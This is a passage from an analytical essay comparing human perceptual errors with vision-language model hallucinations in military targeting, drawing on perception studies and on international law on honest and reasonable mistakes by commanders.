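Researchers also dispute the Bayesian account of human hallucination. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes evidence for two opposite explanations. In one, the brain gives too much weight to expectations, and in the other it gives too much weight to signals it should damp down, such as a person's own inner speech. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* simulated several possible faults and found that slow learning, its equivalent of giving too much weight to expectations, did not fit the evidence well enough. The dispute mainly concerns illness, so it matters less for a healthy soldier who misreads a shape, but it makes human hallucination an unreliable model for explaining machine errors.

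Expectation does not explain every error, either. A half-second deadline made Payne's participants worse at telling guns from tools without strengthening their bias. Vo and colleagues asked a small open model to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for animals with four or five legs. The familiar number of legs probably reduced the model's accuracy, but it was already poor at counting.

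### Whether a shared cause makes the errors the same kind

A commander needs to know what causes an error and what corrects it, and people and models differ in both respects. Even if a soldier and a model both weigh expectation against evidence, they can fail in different situations.

Optical illusions are a useful test because researchers know how people respond to them. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two current models from one developer. For many illusions, the models gave the same wrong answer that people give and, like people, kept giving it after being told the truth. But for several figures they also gave that answer about control images, which don't fool people. The models had apparently recognised the type of figure and answered with what people usually write about it.

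*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) describes a similar error. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Shown a version in which the two circles really were unequal, a model answered that they were the same size. The military equivalent would be a model that recognises a typical picture of a checkpoint and reports rifles, although the men's hands are visibly empty.

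A mirage, in which the model describes an image it never received, is even further from ordinary human error. An analyst facing a blank screen would normally notice. The nearest human case is probably the petty officer on the Vincennes who called out a falling altitude, but he was looking at data about a real aircraft.

### A shovel at dusk

A soldier's error and a model's are most alike when both mistake a real object for something else. Suppose a man walks along the edge of a field at dusk with a shovel on his shoulder. A soldier watching from 200 metres away reports a rifle, and so does a model given a drone picture of the same man.

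The soldier and the model have both been given a briefing that fighters use the path, which sets the starting odds at 10 to 1 for a rifle over a shovel. The view favours a shovel by 3 to 1, so the odds fall to 10/3, or about 3.3 to 1 for a rifle. The table shows how other briefings and a second view would change the odds if the soldier and the model combined the evidence in this simple way.

| Briefing | Expectation | Evidence from the view | Result |
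|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters use the path | Rifle, 10 to 1 | Shovel, 3 to 1 | Rifle, 3.3 to 1 |
| None | Even | Shovel, 3 to 1 | Shovel, 3 to 1 |
| Farmers are clearing ditches | Shovel, 10 to 1 | Shovel, 3 to 1 | Shovel, 30 to 1 |
| Fighters use the path, with a second view | Rifle, 10 to 1 | Shovel, 3 to 1, then 20 to 1 | Shovel, 6 to 1 |

A briefing's influence is easier to test in a model than in a soldier. An analyst can run the model on the same picture in separate sessions, with a briefing about fighters, with one about farmers, and with neither. If the answer changes to match the briefing, it isn't determined by the picture, and the analyst should give the report little weight. A soldier can't forget a briefing, so the same test on people would need several soldiers who hadn't spoken to each other.

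General warnings seem to help models very little. Watanabe and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-32B that the drawing was an illusion and asked it to ignore prior knowledge, but its average answer hardly changed. They also tried 390 short introductions, including one that cast the model as a sniper, and none moved the average towards the correct dot. A hint that contradicted the usual answer helped slightly, but the model came close to the correct dot only when it was told the answer. When Vo and colleagues told five models not to assume anything from prior knowledge, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 1.9 percentage points.

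The briefing about farmers would correct this report, but it would cause the opposite error if the man really had a rifle. Even if the view favoured a rifle by 3 to 1, the briefing would leave the odds at 3.3 to 1 for a shovel.

More time helps a soldier who hasn't yet settled on an answer. Vo and colleagues' volunteers counted legs in altered pictures of animals far more accurately after two seconds than after a fifth of a second. In ten seconds, a soldier can look along a tool's handle for the blade. A model has the same picture however long it takes, unless its software lets it crop and enlarge parts of the image. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, could do this but did so on only 30% of questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% of all questions. Some of that difference may be because the model chose when to crop and enlarge, and may have done so on easier questions.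 When it did so on the altered animals, it still got only 8% right.

A soldier who mistakes a bladed tool for a rifle may see the blade when the man carrying it turns, but if the soldier is already convinced, he may instead take the turn as a fighter preparing to shoot. A model can check a new picture only if software or a person sends it one, preferably without the model's first report. If the prompt includes that report, the model works from the word "rifle" as well as from the new picture.

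In poor enough light, the blade may be invisible to both the soldier and the model, and what they can see may look more like a rifle. In that case, a neutral briefing or more time with the same view would not help, and both would need a closer or brighter picture. Better evidence is the only remedy that works for both, while changes to the briefing or the time available affect them differently.

### Tests that give people and models the same images

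No published study appears to have tested vision-language models on the same images as people who are frightened, exhausted or in danger. The claim that models err no more often than soldiers under stress is therefore untested. Existing comparisons tested volunteers who faced no threat, sometimes under a time limit.

*What's the Catch?* (2026) tested whether people and models could detect video frames in the wrong order, using 72 samples from each of several collections. Each frame looked plausible on its own, so the error was visible only in the sequence. This matters for targeting because the same frames can show a man picking up a weapon or laying it down to surrender, depending on their order. The table lists this result with those of Vo and colleagues and Watanabe and colleagues.

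| Task | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting an altered animal's legs, seen for 0.2 seconds | 50% | 2% (no time limit) |
| The same, seen for 2 seconds | 94% | 2% (no time limit) |
| Detecting video frames in the wrong order | 75–92% | At most 70% |
| Choosing the dot that a line points to | 5% | Under 1% |

People did better on every task, though almost everyone failed to choose the correct dot. The leg-counting task comes closest to testing people under pressure, and they did far better than the models even after a glimpse of a fifth of a second. But the five models date from early 2025 and newer ones do better, and a short glimpse does not test how people perform when they are afraid.

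Other studies involve both people and models but do not compare their error rates. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) asked 120 undergraduates the same questions as the models, but told them that there were no fixed answers and that they should answer by instinct. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds per picture to find a false word in its description, which tests how well people catch existing errors.

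*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compared models with established findings on how people search a picture, but collected no new human data. It proposes limiting people's viewing time to see whether their errors start to resemble a model's. To study targeting, researchers could also add a physical threat, as Nieuwenhuys and colleagues did with plastic bullets, and then give the models the same footage.

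Without such a test, nobody knows what error rate a model would have to match. The German police cadets shot no unarmed people in their video scenarios, while players in the shooter task often shot unarmed targets. Models may also do better than soldiers at some narrow tasks. Two Qwen models rejected all 15 false tank alarms in the Carnegie Mellon test, but no people took that test for comparison.

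Even at the same error rate, a model could make many more errors than a soldier because it can examine many more people. At the 3% false-positive rate used earlier, a soldier who passes 40 unarmed people on a patrol would make about one false report, while a model that checks 10,000 would make about 300.

### What equal error rates would leave out

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, and its designers can leave out fear and anger. Arkin cites a US Army survey from 2006 in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so.

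A model's lack of fear is an advantage, since threatened police officers shot more surrendering suspects. But fear does not always produce more false reports. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the tone experiment with 447 people, pairing the tones with pictures of spiders or flowers. The spider pictures did not raise the overall rate of false reports. Among people who saw them, those who feared spiders most seemed to learn to expect the tone faster, and to drop the expectation faster when the tones became rarer. Their criterion shifted over time, while their sensitivity did not measurably change. This is weak evidence, because the main result only just reached statistical significance and a photograph of a spider is much less frightening than gunfire.

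People can also be kept out of danger without being replaced by a machine, since a drone crew far from the target can wait as safely as a robot can. The team behind the Kabul strike watched from the air for eight hours and still killed ten civilians.

Arkin also argues that robots need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which he illustrates with the Vincennes. The keyboards that Gemini reported in a kitchen suggest that vision-language models are prone to it. Arkin was writing about what designers might build, and he listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. His argument is a reason to work on such machines, but not evidence that a model trained on human text and photographs has the qualities he describes.

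Vision-language models can also learn human prejudices. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used sets of images that show much the same scene but vary the person's race or gender. In one set, an early model called mPLUG-Owl reported a nonexistent handgun in the image of a Black man and a nonexistent knife in the image of a white woman. Two answers are too few to establish a rate, but they resemble the bias that Payne and Correll found in people.

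Other differences favour the soldier, who can walk closer, call out to the man, or tell a commander "I'm not sure". These abilities do not always help. The second F-15 pilot over Iraq did not say that he was unsure what he had seen, and when an officer on the Vincennes spoke up, the captain did little more than raise a hand. Still, an army can order its soldiers to report doubt and can discipline those who hide it. A developer can train a model to write "I'm not sure", but this helps only if the model writes it more often when it is wrong.

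The largest difference is that every copy of a model can repeat the same error. Vo and colleagues ran two models five times on the same questions, and on average 93% of the answers to a question matched its most frequent answer. The models were right 18% of the time, and were right at least once in five attempts on only 27% of the questions. If a hundred drones carry the same model and it misclassifies a shovel at dusk as a rifle, farmers along the whole front are at risk on the same evening. Matching reports from several drones could also be mistaken for confirmation.

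People's answers usually vary more than a model's, though this depends on the model. On the dot question, the spread of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers was about a quarter of that of people's answers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers varied almost as much as people's. The comparison is rough because it compares different people with repeated runs of one model. Varied answers also don't guarantee a correction, since 125 of the 131 people missed the correct dot and averaging their answers would not have found it.

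Once someone finds an error in a model and the developer corrects it, every copy can receive the correction, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Until then, every copy has the same error. Hallucination would therefore remain a special reason for caution even if models and soldiers erred equally often. It is a stronger reason to limit how many decisions depend on one model than to ban models from every task.

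### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A soldier who shoots the man with the shovel, believing him to be an armed fighter, has made a mistake of fact. The soldier may have understood the law correctly and been wrong only about the man.

Whether such a mistake excuses the soldier depends on which law applies. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack civilians, so a soldier who honestly took the man for a fighter may lack that intention even if the belief was careless. A court would still ask whether the belief was reasonable, partly because an absurd belief is less likely to be honest. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as well as intent for a similar crime,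 which could cover a soldier who noticed an obvious reason for doubt and fired anyway. For some offences, US military law excuses a mistake only if it is reasonable as well as honest.

Courts judge reasonableness by what the person knew at the time. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over destroying homes and towns in northern Norway. The destruction turned out to be unnecessary, but the tribunal accepted that Rendulic had honestly judged it necessary on the information he had.

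An attack can be careless without being a war crime. *Mistakes in War* (2024) cites the US bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after which the US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

The state may be responsible even when the soldier is not guilty of a crime, but the law is also unsettled on how a mistake affects the state's responsibility. In a student thesis on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, the airliner that Iran shot down in 2020, Regojo Montero argues that a reasonable mistake should reduce the reparations a state owes, but treats that case as a negligent mistake with no possible excuse. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that the law on mistakes was already unclear before AI, and that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon.

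A model has no belief for a court to examine, so the court would look at the people who relied on its report. A commander could easily have an honest belief in a model's false report of a rifle. Whether that belief was also reasonable would depend on how well the model had performed on similar pictures, what other evidence was available, and how much time the commander had. The commander still has a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

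Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that models of this kind always have some margin of error and can present false information confidently. That alone doesn't make it unreasonable to rely on them, because scouts also err and commanders may rely on scouts. But a commander can ask a scout exactly what was visible, and may know how often that scout has been right. For a model, a tested error rate would largely have to replace these checks, and no public test measures how often models report unarmed people as armed. Unless the armed forces have their own test results for this error, a commander would struggle to show that relying on the model's report was reasonable.

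It also matters whether the commander knows what a report is based on. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flags a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store because of its size, heat and activity. A commander who saw those three clues could ask what else would produce them, and a crowded shelter is an obvious answer. The commander would have less reason to ask if shown only the words "weapons store".

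Calling a mistaken strike "human error" can hide the system's part in it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* makes this objection to an internal US report that blamed the strike on a common human error and cleared the technology. Software shapes which information reaches people and in what form, so a person's mistake may originate in the software. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces could gradually come to accept probabilistic outputs in place of legal judgment. If that became normal, more commanders could argue that they had done what any reasonable commander would do.

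Armed forces could set the standard in advance. Australia's have not yet done so, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The article describes the country's March 2026 defence AI policy as welcome, but reports that the targeting doctrine needed to turn it into working procedures is still under review.

If a model mistakes a man's shovel for a rifle, whether the commander's error is reasonable depends in large part on whether the shot could have waited. If a patrol is under fire, the model has a good record on similar pictures, and an analyst who checked the frame also thinks the object is a rifle, a commander who approves the shot may have made a reasonable mistake. If nobody is in danger and the drone can circle for another ten minutes, approving the same shot on the model's one-word answer would be very hard to defend, even if the commander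 sincerely believed it.
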